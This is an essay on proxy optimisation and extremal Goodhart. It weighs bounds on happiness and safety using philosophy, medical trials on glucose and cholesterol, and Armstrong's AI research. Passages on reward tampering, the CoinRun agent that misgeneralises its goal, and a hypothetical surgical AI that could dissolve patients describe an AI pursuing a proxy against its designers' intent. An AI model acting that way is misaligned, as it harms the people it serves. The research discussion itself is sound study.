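Hedonists think they already know what to maximise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes value hedonism as the view that pleasure is the whole answer to what is good in life. Classical utilitarians who accept it want the greatest total of pleasure over pain. They would regard edited survey answers as fraud, but real bliss is what they want, and they think no amount of it is harmful. They can object to confinement when it makes people miserable. But if the people in Armstrong's concrete coffins felt real, lasting bliss, a consistent hedonist would have to call that a success.

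The philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, and critics sometimes compare his project to an AI system that tampers with its reward. In *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering*, Pearce (2026) replies that an AI's reward is a proxy because designers outside the system chose it to stand for something else. He regards human pleasure as the organism's own evaluation of its state, which nobody designed to stand for flourishing, so making people feel better doesn't create a gap between a proxy and a real goal.

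This answers anyone who thinks pleasure stands in for some designer's purpose, but not people who simply care about things besides pleasure. Pearce accepts that flourishing also involves achievement, relationships and knowledge, and says his project would leave them intact. He also concedes that a genetic change that increased people's enjoyment but removed their motivation to do anything would resemble reward hacking. Someone who believed only pleasure mattered would have much less reason to worry about that.

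Pearce proposes raising the level around which moods vary. Suppose moods now run from −10 to 10, with bereavement at −8 and falling in love at 9. Adding 20 to every mood would put bereavement at 12 and falling in love at 29. Nobody would suffer, and people could still tell from their moods which events were better. If every mood were 30, moods would carry no information about what happened. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *David Pearce* contrasts his "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss" with bliss that is always at its maximum.

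*Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (Pearce, 2019) considers why almost nobody is drawn to utilitronium, a hypothetical form of matter that produces as much pleasure as possible. One reason it gives is that people expect to lose themselves if they are converted into it, whereas a higher range of moods would seem to preserve most of their values and memories.

On his website HedWeb, Pearce calls himself a negative utilitarian, meaning that he gives ethical priority to preventing suffering. He says that classical utilitarianism would oblige a future superintelligence to destroy even a blissful civilisation and turn it into utilitronium, and that his own view would not. Read strictly, his view implies that once all suffering is gone, including boredom and faint regret, more pleasure adds no value. Pearce therefore offers no support for a bound near present levels of happiness, but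 he isn't asking for unlimited maximisation either.

### Counting the other goods

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, thinks the mistake is to count only one good. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, he recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery and be far more fun than doing the science. Yudkowsky agreed that they might be more fun, but said he would make sure never to take them.

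People usually feel happier when they get what they want, but Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't make happiness their only aim. Someone who takes ibuprofen while writing an article may value the pain relief for its own sake, but their main reason could be to finish the article. To reduce all value to happiness, a hedonist has to meet the demanding standard of showing that nothing else ever counts as a reason.

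Yudkowsky doesn't value art or discoveries in isolation either. A screensaver that made beautiful pictures nobody ever saw would be worth nothing to him. Full value seems to require both a real discovery and someone who enjoys it. The simplest formula with this property takes the smaller of the two amounts. With 10 units of discovery and 10 of joy, the value is 10, and a pill that raises joy to 1,000 leaves the value at 10. This formula gives joy without discovery no value, while Yudkowsky gives it some. Still, it shows that a pluralist can reject the pill world without thinking that joy becomes harmful at any level.

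Some of his other examples are harder to turn into a measure. He would be disturbed if people retreated into simulations and fell in love with characters who had no minds, even if those people never found out. He also cares whether people shaped their own future or a hidden manipulator shaped it for them. On this view, two lives with identical feelings could differ in value. Surveys and brain scans couldn't detect the difference, so a good measure would have to cover how the feelings came about.

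All this rests on intuition. A hedonist could say that Yudkowsky, like a patient who refuses antibiotics to keep his body natural, is giving up a real benefit for the sake of an idea.

### A cap on value instead of on the measure

Counting several goods doesn't help much if a system just adds them up, because a huge amount of one can then outweigh the loss of all the others. The philosopher Larry Temkin sketched a way around this, called the capped model, in his 2012 book *Rethinking the Good*. The book's main theme, according to Kraut's review, is how people trade quality against quantity. Temkin's model gives an outcome a separate score for each ideal, such as happiness, freedom or equality, and limits how much each ideal can add to the total. For example, happiness and freedom might add at most 10 points each.

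| Happiness | Freedom | Plain sum | Capped sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,010 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 |

The plain sum gives bliss without freedom a score of 1,000 and a balanced life a score of 20. The capped sum gives them 10 and 20, so the balanced life ranks higher. But if freedom stays at 10, raising happiness from 10 to 1,000 does not lower the capped score. The capped model therefore supports the claim that the value of happiness levels off, but not the claim that more happiness eventually makes things worse. It limits how much happiness can add to the score without limiting how happy people may be.

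Many people find it implausible that more of a good thing could add no value. One amendment lets the value of each good approach its cap without reaching it, as on the earlier levelling-off curve, 100x/(100 + x), so more happiness is always a little better.

Even the amended model can count an improvement as a loss. Suppose everyone in a large population is equally happy and their happiness totals 10,000, which contributes 99.0 points. Some of them then become much happier, while nobody becomes less happy. The total rises to 50,000, but its contribution only to 99.8. If the new inequality subtracts even 1 point, the model ranks this world below the old one. A cap also makes the value of new happiness depend on how much already exists. If the cap covers all of history, the happiness of ancient Egyptians affects how much another happy life would add today.

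An AI system maximising a capped sum would at least pursue other goods once extra happiness added little to the total. But it would have no reason to protect any good its designers had left out of the sum.

### Discounting for doubt

A system might cope with an incomplete list if it allowed for its own uncertainty. Suppose it has seen only low levels of a measure, x. It thinks that true value either keeps rising, as x, or has the turning point described earlier, x − x²/100. If it gives the turning point a probability of p, the expected value is

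x − px²/100

which is highest at x = 50/p. The system therefore stops somewhere even though nobody has set a bound. A more cautious system could subtract five standard deviations of its uncertainty from the expected value of each option. The standard deviation here is √(p(1 − p)) × x²/100.

| Probability given to a turning point | Where the system stops, using expected value | Where it stops after subtracting five standard deviations |
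|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 17 |
| 10% | 500 | 31 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 50,000 | 314 |
| 0 | never | never |

When the probability of a turning point is 1%, a system that considers only expected value continues to 5,000. If the turning point is real, true value there would be −245,000. The cautious system stops at 99, just before true value would reach zero.

The result depends on the system's prior, the probabilities it assigns before it sees any evidence. The prior must give a non-negligible probability to the link between the measure and true value failing at high levels. Evidence from low levels will do little to correct a bad prior, because the two curves are almost identical there. The system must also be more uncertain about levels further from the tested range. A system that considers only straight lines will instead become more confident about x = 5,000 with every observation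 at x = 3.

The stopping point also depends on the size of the discount. When p is 1%, subtracting one standard deviation instead of five moves it from 99 to 457, so a designer who chooses the size of the discount is indirectly choosing a bound. But unlike a bound on health, the discount would favour a familiar vaccine over a plan to rebuild the human body that promised the same gain.

One reader of Steiner's essay pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, because the future differs from the past and people want advanced AI to invent new technologies. A system in that position would have to compare uncertainties that it had little basis for estimating.

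### Whether anyone could confirm a measure

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth describes the main difficulty as a dilemma. A broad measure might capture everything people value, but nobody can write it down and use it, while a measure narrow enough to use leaves things out. Combining several measures doesn't fully solve the problem, because the features they all miss may be difficult or impossible to measure. Thought experiments such as the discovery pill can expose an omission by separating things that normally go together, but only if someone thinks of the right one.

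Optimising a measure that satisfies one group of people might be ruinous by other people's standards. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the claim that value is fragile, meaning that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong goal tends to produce a worthless future. He asks why this would apply to differences between humans and AI systems but not to differences between humans. Yudkowsky thinks that a future of experience machines, or of one perfect experience repeated forever, would have no value. Some of Carlsmith's friends would welcome such a future, given their ethical views.

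Classical and negative utilitarians are similar in many ways, but if each followed their theory to the extreme, one would seek a universe full of bliss and the other an empty one. Classical utilitarians might even split over slightly different definitions of the best pleasure. Carlsmith considers it a strong and convenient hypothesis that everyone would agree after enough reflection, and thinks it still needs a defence.

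He doesn't conclude that value is fragile, and he expects that a great many people would create futures far better than a worthless one. By the 2ε result, if two people's valuations of every possible outcome were within 1 point of each other, neither would lose more than 2 points by letting the other choose. The fragility argument therefore depends on differences that are small in ordinary cases and grow in extreme ones. Hedonists and pluralists seem to differ in this way, since they agree about treating depression and disagree completely about utilitronium.

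Carlsmith also says people's selfish desires may "saturate", leaving more room for concern about others, and asks whether an AI's values could do the same. Caps like Temkin's would make values saturate, and this would make compromise easier, because a hedonist whose own good had nearly reached its cap would gain little by taking resources from a pluralist. But people would still have to agree on which goods to include and where to set the caps.

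To show that a better measure could replace a bound, someone would have to state a formula for welfare, or a reliable process for producing one, and prove that it protects the other things people value. Independent critics would have to judge the outcomes good even when the formula was strongly optimised, well beyond the range of the data used to build it. People with different moral views would also have to rank those outcomes in much the same way after reflection. If critics kept finding valuable things the formula had left out, and adding each one changed which outcome ranked highest, the formula would not be ready to be optimised without a bound.

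## The case that ranges around present levels block improvement

Present levels are whatever history produced, not levels anybody picked for being good, and they include a great deal of misery and danger. A bound near them still looks like the safe choice until somebody has a measure good enough to maximise without a limit, because people have observed those levels.

### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised a way to check whether people have a reason for preferring the present level of something or are just used to it. Their main example is intelligence. If a safe, affordable treatment could make everyone somewhat more intelligent, some people would expect the overall results to be bad, because cleverer people might get bored sooner, compete harder and invent deadlier weapons. Bostrom and Ord would ask them whether it would be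 good to make everyone somewhat less intelligent. Hardly anyone thinks so. A person who rejects both changes is claiming that present intelligence is at a local optimum, a level from which any small move makes things worse, and should explain why. If they can't, Bostrom and Ord suspect status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

The test works because local optima are rare. Suppose there is one best level of happiness, equally likely to be anywhere on a scale from 0 to 100. People at 50 then have only a 4% chance of being within 2 points of it.

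There is also evidence that people favour what they already have. In one survey that Bostrom and Ord cite, California electricity customers chose between six combinations of price and reliability. Among those who already had a much more reliable supply than the others, 60.2% chose to keep it, and 5.7% wanted the cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3% chose to keep their unreliable service and 5.8% wanted the reliable one. It is unlikely that both groups happened to have the supply that suited them best.

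Bostrom and Ord mention emotional well-being as another use for the test. Suppose people report an average happiness of 7 out of 10, and a rule keeps the average between 6 and 8. Few people would welcome a fall to 5, so a defender of the rule has to explain why a rise to 9 would also be bad. The defender isn't claiming that 7 is ideal, which makes the rule slightly easier to defend. But somebody set the limit at 8 by measuring up from today's average, which is an accident.

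The same goes for safety. If a country has 10,000 accidental deaths a year, nobody thinks 12,000 would be better, so anyone who objects to 8,000 needs a reason. The test is a weaker objection to limits on safety restrictions. A town that has tried speed limits of 20, 30 and 40 kilometres an hour and settled on 30 can consistently oppose both a higher and a lower limit, because it has compared them.

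The reversal test is less conclusive about very large changes, as Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote. On the scale from 0 to 100, there is an 80% chance that the best level lies within 40 points of the present one. Someone can therefore oppose a jump from 50 to 90 without believing that 50 is ideal, since the best level might be 65. Wireheading and confinement are jumps of this kind. So the test, though a strong objection to a bound just above present levels, is a weak objection to one much further out.

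Bostrom and Ord have a second version, the double reversal test, for people who worry that the change itself would do harm. In it, a chemical gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage, so everyone takes a treatment that permanently raises intelligence just enough to compensate. Years later, the chemical starts to disappear. Unless somebody intervenes, people will end up more intelligent than they were before the accident. It would be absurd to pour poison into the water to prevent this. It is then hard to see why the treatment would have been bad without the accident, since the result is the same.

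The story works equally well for happiness if a pollutant lowers everyone's mood by a point and a harmless treatment restores it. For safety, whether it works depends on the treatment. Suppose an epidemic raises the death rate, and people bring it back to normal either with a vaccine that also prevents other diseases or by staying indoors. When the epidemic ends, nobody would want to give up the vaccine's protection, but nearly everyone would want to go outside. Keeping either measure might push the death rate below its old level by the same amount, so an upper bound on safety would treat the two cases alike.

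### Answers to the test

Bostrom and Ord discuss four ways to defend the present level, one of which is evolutionary adaptation. For example, the ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to its best value, because natural selection would have weeded out much worse ratios. This reasoning holds only if the trait does the same job now as it did in the Stone Age, the trade-offs haven't changed, evolution had time to find the best value, and whatever helped people reproduce also helps them live well. Happiness clearly fails the last condition. Natural selection favours traits that spread genes, whether or not they make anyone happy, so people may have inherited moods well below what is best for them.

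Transition costs are another possible defence. The United States could reasonably keep its old units even if the metric system is better, because switching is expensive. However, a society pays such costs once and benefits permanently, so they are usually a reason to change slowly. Extremal Goodhart doesn't support this defence, because transition costs have nothing to do with whether a measure still tracks true value.

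A small gain in intelligence benefits the person who gets it, but a very large one might turn them into somebody else, which could be bad for the original person. Bostrom and Ord reply that children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks growing up is bad for them. A defender of bounds could still use the original argument against turning people into utilitronium, but not against curing depression. If the worry is that people won't survive the change as themselves, a floor that protects their memories and character would address it more directly than a bound on happiness.

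Only the last answer, risk, fits extremal Goodhart. Even people who aren't at the best level may sensibly stay where they are if the possible gain from changing is small and the possible loss is very large. This is the basic argument for upper bounds, in which a bet could gain 1 or lose 50.

Bostrom and Ord accept the reasoning but think people tend to apply it only to unexpected harms, because disasters are easier to picture than unexpected benefits. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen literature, music or humour. Adding a 1% chance of an unexpected gain of 100 to the bet raises the break-even chance of failure from about 2% to 3.9%. If the gain is 1,000, it rises to about 22%. The answer therefore depends heavily on a guess about benefits that nobody can describe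 yet.

The risk also depends on how people reach the new level. If the tribe's children simply grew up cleverer, nobody would have selected that future for its score on a measure, and the surprises could be good or bad. A very strong search for reported happiness is more likely to bring bad surprises, as in Armstrong's example of apples and bananas. The risk argument is therefore much weaker against ordinary progress in medicine or mental health.

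Defenders of bounds can also deny that they think present levels are best. They may be claiming only that higher levels are untested. They would then have a different reason for each bound. The floor would be justified because people have plenty of experience of more misery and danger and know that both are bad, and the upper bound because nobody has experience of a society far happier than any today.

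The US President's Council on Bioethics took a similar position on ageing. It described possible problems with much longer lives, but said it would not favour shorter ones and did not consider the present lifespan ideal. Bostrom and Ord thought that if the Council believed both a longer and a shorter maximum lifespan would be worse, it should explain why. Being untested is not enough reason to reject a change, because nearly every good thing about modern life was once untested.

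### Bounds that people might have set in the past

Around 1800, roughly 43% of the world's children died before age five, according to estimates published by Our World in Data. The United Nations estimates that the figure was 9.3% in 1990 and 3.7% in 2023. In the safest countries it is below 0.3%.

Suppose that in 1800 a world government had forbidden child mortality to fall below 30%, because nobody knew what a society with fewer child deaths would be like. With about 130 million births a year, about 39 million young children would now die each year under that rule, compared with just under 5 million who actually do. The consequences of lower mortality really were uncertain. Populations grew very quickly as mortality fell, and some people predicted famine, but parents later began to have fewer children. Nobody has found a level of child mortality below which further reductions made societies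 worse off.

The fall in child deaths is the best historical evidence against ranges around present levels, but it has limits. Child deaths cannot fall below zero, so this measure, unlike pleasure, has no distant extreme. People also used mild methods, introducing clean water, vaccines and better food gradually and seeing the results as they went. A powerful system ordered to eliminate the last few deaths might keep every child indoors or prevent births altogether.

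The UN Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that the world's food supply rose from about 2,200 kilocalories per person per day in 1961 to nearly 3,000 in 2022. A bound at the 1961 level would have been terrible, because hunger was widespread at that average. But by 2022, according to the World Health Organization, one in eight people was living with obesity, and the rate among adults had more than doubled since 1990.

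Food energy therefore does have a turning point, although the supply figures include wasted food, and obesity also depends on what people eat and how much they move. Even so, a cap on the world average would be a poor remedy because the average includes people on both sides of the turning point. The FAO counted some 673 million hungry people in 2024.

Doctors described the ill effects of overeating long before obesity became common, so there was some warning. When people already differ widely on a measure, those at the far end can show what might happen if everyone reached their level. But they may also differ in other ways, and medical trials have shown how misleading such comparisons can be.

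### Lower blood glucose and lower cholesterol

People with type 2 diabetes have too much glucose in their blood. Doctors track it with glycated haemoglobin, the share of a blood protein that has glucose attached, which reflects the average glucose level over two or three months. In studies that followed patients without changing their treatment, each additional percentage point was associated with a 12% to 14% higher risk of death. Lowering the level to that of a healthy person therefore seemed reasonable.

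The ACCORD trial tested this in 10,251 patients in the United States and Canada (ACCORD Study Group, 2008, *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes*). Their average age was 62, their median level was 8.1%, and all of them had heart disease or a high risk of it. Researchers randomly assigned half to an intensive treatment that aimed for a level below 6.0%, which is normal for people without diabetes, and half to a standard treatment that aimed for 7.0% to 7.9%. Within a year, the median level was 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group.

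After an average of 3.5 years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group, or one extra death for every 95 patients treated. The researchers stopped the intensive treatment in February 2008, 17 months early. The trial's main outcome, which combined non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and deaths from heart and artery disease, had occurred in 352 intensive patients and 371 standard patients, a difference that chance could explain. Non-fatal heart attacks were less common in the intensive group (3.6% against 4.6%), but deaths from heart and artery disease were more common (2.6% against 1.8%). The treatment would have looked successful to someone who checked only blood glucose and non-fatal heart attacks.

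Two other large trials make it doubtful that the turning point lies between 7.5% and 6.4%. The figures below come from *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes*, a review that compares the trials.

| Trial | Patients | Median level reached, intensive and standard | Deaths from any cause with intensive treatment | Severe low blood glucose, intensive and standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | 10,251 | 6.4% and 7.5% | up 22% | 16.2% and 5.1% |
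| ADVANCE | 11,140 | 6.4% and 7.0% | down 7% (could be chance) | 2.7% and 1.0% |
| VADT | 1,791 | 6.9% and 8.4% | up 6.5% (could be chance) | 21.1% and 9.9% |

Patients treated intensively in ADVANCE reached an HbA1c of 6.4%, as they did in ACCORD, but with no sign of extra deaths. They had started at 7.2% instead of 8.1%, so they needed a smaller reduction. In ACCORD, doctors lowered the level by about 1.4 points in four months, using more drugs in more combinations, and patients gained an average of 3.5 kilograms in three years. The ACCORD Study Group listed the speed of the reduction, its size, the level itself and drug interactions as possible causes, but found no clear explanation. The harm in ACCORD may have come mainly from how doctors reached the new level.

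The finding is also somewhat uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in deaths ran from 1% to 46%, so the true effect could have been very small. After five years, with the treatment relaxed, deaths were still more common in the intensive group, at 7.6% against 6.4%, according to NEJM. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* (2016) reports that by nine years, deaths from any cause no longer differed between the groups, although deaths from heart and artery disease were still about 20% more likely with intensive treatment. When researchers combined the patients from ACCORD, ADVANCE, VADT and an earlier British trial, they found fewer heart attacks with intensive treatment and no difference in mortality.

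Doctors responded with flexible goals. The American Diabetes Association (2024), in *Glycemic Goals and Hypoglycemia*, recommends a level below 7% for many adults. It accepts lower levels for people who can reach them safely, and levels up to 8% for those whom strict treatment would probably harm more than help. For patients who wear a continuous glucose monitor, it recommends a two-sided range, with more than 70% of the time spent between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and less than 4% below 70. It also notes that several newer drugs don't cause dangerously low glucose, so a level that was risky to pursue in 2008 may be safer to pursue now.

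LDL cholesterol, which builds up in artery walls, looked like a similar case. Statins lower it, and in the 2010s researchers began to test evolocumab, an injected antibody that makes the liver remove much more of it from the blood. The FOURIER trial gave either evolocumab or a placebo to 27,564 patients who had diseased arteries and were already taking statins. The evolocumab dose was fixed, however low a patient's LDL fell. *Impact of early initiation of PCSK9I monoclonal antibodies after acute coronary syndrome* reports that the drug cut LDL by 59%. A patient who started at 90 mg/dL would therefore have ended up at about 37.

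This time the benefit continued. *Optimal Medical Therapy Targeting Lipids and Inflammation for Secondary Prevention* reports that over a median of 2.2 years, 1,344 patients on evolocumab died of heart or artery disease, had a heart attack or stroke, or needed urgent hospital care or a procedure to reopen an artery, compared with 1,563 on placebo. Side effects were about as common in both groups. *Focus on Baseline LDL-C and Patient Risk, Not Drug Type* reports that the lower a patient's LDL fell, the fewer such events there were, with no sign of a turning point. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main result because patients weren't randomly assigned to the LDL levels they reached.

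However, evolocumab has not clearly reduced deaths. *Impact of Evolocumab on LDL‐Cholesterol and Cardiovascular Outcomes* pools nine trials with 67,662 patients who had heart or artery disease, and finds 26% fewer heart attacks but no definite reduction in deaths from these diseases. The FOURIER trial may have been too short to show a reduction in deaths.

A longer trial, VESALIUS-CV, tested evolocumab in 12,257 people who had diseased arteries or high-risk diabetes but had never had a heart attack or stroke. Over a median of 4.6 years, 6.2% of those on evolocumab died of coronary heart disease or had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 8.0% of those on placebo. *A narrative review of PCSK9 inhibitors* reports no significant differences in safety. In its summary of the new American guideline, the American College of Cardiology (ACC, 2026) gives goals of below 100 mg/dL for people at borderline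 or intermediate risk, below 70 for those at high risk, and below 55 for patients with diseased arteries at very high risk. None of these goals has a lower limit. Two leaders of the committee that wrote the guideline already want later versions to extend the goal of 55 to everyone with diseased arteries.

A rule against going below the usual levels would have prevented the 54 extra deaths in ACCORD. Under the same rule, 219 more patients in FOURIER would have had a heart attack, a stroke or one of the other events. In both cases, data from ordinary levels suggested that lower would be better. Doctors did know that very low glucose can cause a coma or death, which was a reason for caution. But the ACCORD researchers attributed only one death in each group to very low glucose, so it may have been the wrong reason.

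### The cost of a permanent bound

Doctors could correct their mistake about glucose, and they lowered their cholesterol goals as the evidence came in. A permanent bound would rule out changes like the one to cholesterol goals. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom defines an existential catastrophe as the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. One of his four types is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. Another is flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity but achieves only a small part of the value it could have had. A permanent bound on happiness might count as flawed realisation even if it left technology untouched.

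How much value people would lose to such a bound depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose people could eventually reach 10,000 units of some good, and a bound stops them earlier. The table shows how much of the achievable value they would keep on two of the earlier curves.

| Permanent bound | If value keeps rising (x) | If value levels off (100x/(100 + x)) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 92% |
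| 5,000 | 50% | 99% |

A bound of 1,000 would be a small loss to someone who thinks value levels off, but would cut off nine-tenths of the possible value for someone who thinks it keeps rising. The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examine this difference in *No Easy Eutopia*, part of the *Better Futures* series (2025) from the research organisation Forethought. They argue that if value rises in proportion to resources, a nearly ideal future has to use almost all available resources in almost the best way.

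They add that levelling off doesn't always make a limited future good enough. It matters whether the value of humanity's own contribution levels off or the value of the whole universe does. Suppose the value of the whole universe levels off, and 10,000 units of the good already exist on distant planets. Another 20 units from humanity would then add almost exactly twice as much value as another 10, because both amounts are tiny compared with the existing total. The bound would therefore remove nearly the same share of the value humanity could add as it would if value never levelled off. Bad things may also need to be counted separately. If the value of happiness levels off but the badness of suffering doesn't, a small share of suffering could ruin a huge civilisation, and a bound on happiness wouldn't prevent that.

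The curve also affects how much risk people should accept to escape a bound. Suppose they must choose once between staying at 100 forever and trying for 10,000, with some chance of losing everything. If value keeps rising, the attempt is worthwhile on average unless the chance of ruin exceeds 99%. If value levels off, the highest acceptable chance of ruin is about 49%. Both figures would be lower if failure meant something worse than nothing, such as lasting torment. Many people would see the 99% figure as a reason to doubt the curve that keeps rising, or to doubt that anyone should maximise averages when so much is at stake.

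Defenders of bounds reasonably reply that the choice need not be permanent. A provisional bound only delays improvement. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom himself calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A century's delay would therefore do little harm to the distant future if it made disaster even slightly less likely.

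People alive during that century might suffer a great deal. Someone with severe depression gains nothing from a bound that loosens after their death, so there is reason to apply the bound to average or extreme levels and never to the relief of misery. A provisional bound could also become permanent by accident if the institution or machine that enforces it becomes too powerful for anyone to overrule. And if even volunteers in a small trial may not go above the bound, nobody can collect the evidence that would justify raising it. Cardiologists learned the benefits of very low LDL from thousands of patients who had agreed to let theirs fall below the usual goal.

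## The case for an upper bound that moves with evidence

An upper bound on happiness or safety could move with the evidence, as cardiologists' goals for LDL do. People would raise it when a slightly higher level turned out well and lower it when that level turned out badly. They would need a way to tell good results from bad ones other than the measure itself, which goes up in both cases.

### A surgeon that could use acid

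*If I were a well-intentioned AI* (Armstrong, 2020) considers what a well-meaning system could do if it didn't know exactly what people wanted. In the part of the series on extremal Goodhart, the system has to cure cancer. It has seen examples of surgeons cutting out growths, each scored by roughly how many cancer cells remained. It can now cut out the growth with a scalpel as the surgeons did, remove it much more effectively with a laser, or dissolve the patient in acid.

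If the system copies the best surgeons, it will use the scalpel and do about as well as they did. The laser and the acid both have higher predicted scores than any surgeon achieved, and both are outside the tested range. The scores therefore give no reason to reject the acid, and a ban on unfamiliar methods would rule out the laser too.

Armstrong's system would search the follow-up records for other features that go with a high score. Patients whose operations succeed tend to survive for years and to thank the surgeon. They may also pay more tax and develop dementia more often, because they live longer. They may complain more about pain, because patients who have heard that their operation failed complain about other things instead. Armstrong calls these features the "web of connotations" around successful surgery. A system that raises its score while keeping them at their usual levels will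 reject the acid, because patients dissolved in it don't survive.

The same rule also preserves the bad features. Even if the system chose the laser, it would make sure that patients suffered the usual pain and kept the usual risk of dementia, and it would prompt them to say thank you and file their tax returns.

| Method | Cancer cells left | Patient survives | Usual pain and dementia risk |
|---|---|---|---|
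| Scalpel | some | yes | yes |
| Laser, keeping every usual feature | few | yes | yes, on purpose |
| Laser, with permission to change the bad features | few | yes | lower |
| Acid | none | no | no patient left |

To do better, the system needs people to tell it which features may change. Armstrong suggests that they could describe imaginary operations better than any real one, such as a cheap, painless cure after which the patient soon goes home. Even after learning that pain is bad, the system should reduce it only until the features that normally go with being free of pain begin to disappear. People who aren't in pain usually have better lives in many other ways, but people who spend every moment drugged and cheerful do not, so the system would stop before putting patients in that state.

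The upper bound on painlessness comes from evidence. Armstrong thinks this makes it easier to set than the fraction q in a quantilizer, which designers have no obvious way to choose. However, familiar patterns also break when things go well. Before anaesthetics, a surgeon would have seen pain in practically every successful operation, so the first painless one would have looked like a serious anomaly. A broken pattern is a reason to stop and ask, but it doesn't prove anything has gone wrong. A feature that nobody recorded could also vanish without breaking any pattern the system checks.

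Armstrong would add further caution, because people underestimate how uncertain they are. The system should begin with small changes and make larger ones as people respond. It should also treat their answers as somewhat unreliable, since it can find options they would never have thought of, and they will tend to approve whichever it describes most attractively. Another part of the series, *If I were a well-intentioned AI... II*, points out that people's fear of Goodhart effects is evidence from which a system can infer, for example, that the things people value may have diminishing returns.

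### Learning to be less conservative

Armstrong turned the idea into a research plan, *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*. It builds on two small test environments from Victoria Krakovna, who studies how to prevent unwanted side effects from AI systems. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a person, and the agent should reach its goal without knocking the sushi off. In the other, the agent should rescue a vase before it falls off a belt. A rule that keeps the world close to what would have happened without the agent protects the sushi. But it might also lead the agent to rescue the vase, collect its reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have smashed without the agent.

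Armstrong objects that such rules measure distance from a baseline without considering what is good or bad. An agent could learn more from what typically happens, because people usually eat the sushi they order and rarely put precious vases on unsafe belts. He proposed building many similar environments with simulated people, where life goes acceptably well without the agent. The agent would get a job, such as cleaning or carrying things, and have to learn from its surroundings what to leave alone.

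Armstrong expected the first version to be far too conservative, like the surgeon who preserves pain. He planned to relax it next while keeping as much of the protection as possible. The plan includes no results, so it isn't evidence that an agent can learn which restrictions to drop. A reader pointed out that earlier research had combined a specified goal with preferences inferred from the state of the world, and Armstrong agreed that this was very relevant.

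### When one goal turns into two

Armstrong and his colleagues built and tested systems for a narrower task, noticing that a goal has become ambiguous. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) define the term as taking a concept, feature or goal from one context and extending it safely to a more general one. They think AI systems need this ability because concepts can shift or break down as the world changes, a problem they call model splintering. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives the example of energy, which meant something slightly different after relativity but was still recognisably the same idea.

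*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* describes a test that Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong worked, made from his example of happy and sad faces with matching labels. An algorithm first sees labelled images in which face and text always agree, then unlabelled images in which they sometimes conflict. It has to produce one classifier for faces and another for text, so that a person can say which was intended. When face and text conflicted in 10% of the unlabelled images, the company's method scored 92.5%, while mostly random behaviour can score 75%. One reader thought the task was closer to sorting images into groups than to coping with an unfamiliar world. The company replied that it meant the test as a toy model for monitoring AI systems already in use.

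In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried the approach on an agent that plays the simple video game of the same name, in which a character dodges monsters and lava to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. The researchers then put the coin in random places and gave the agent no further rewards. A normally trained agent kept running to the right and picked up the coin only if it was on the way.

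Their own agent used ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). It explored 50 of the new levels and compared what it saw with situations that had or hadn't earned a reward in training. This gave it two possible goals, reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A "prudent" version pursued the average of the two. Another version showed a person one picture for each goal, asked which was correct, then trained on the chosen goal. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

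| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Normal training | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% |

One answer helped considerably, though the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. ACE is also proprietary, and the experiment covers only one game. A more basic limitation is that the agent had to explore levels with the coin in new places before it could tell the two goals apart. This does no harm in a game. With happiness, the equivalent would be to observe people whose reported happiness no longer matched how well their lives were going, and the bound is supposed to prevent that mismatch.

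Some evidence supports widening the tested range gradually. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a series of agents that differed in how often the coin was placed randomly during training. The more often the coin was placed randomly, the less likely an agent was to run past it to the end of the level.

Similar methods, which train several models to disagree, also depend on suitable examples. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) finds that the best way to encourage disagreement depends on how often the misleading feature still matches the real one in the unlabelled data. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) describes it as unclear how to apply earlier methods to realistic, large-scale problems, and proposes using hard examples from ordinary training data instead.

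Armstrong said in 2022 that whether human values can extend safely to extreme conditions is more a question for experiment than for theory. The HappyFaces and CoinRun results show that a system can sometimes identify the right question, but neither experiment tested a bound that loosened in response to the answers.

### Chill optimization

Neth proposes a simpler procedure, which he calls chill optimization. People build the best measure they can and start increasing it. If true value begins to fall, they stop, try to build a better measure, and repeat the process.

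Suppose people raise x in steps of 10 on the earlier curve with a turning point, x − x²/100. True value reaches 25 at x = 50 and falls to 24 at x = 60, so they stop there, having lost 1. If they had kept going to 100, they would have lost all 25. To stop in time, they only need to know whether true value rose or fell after each step, not the formula or how high the value is.

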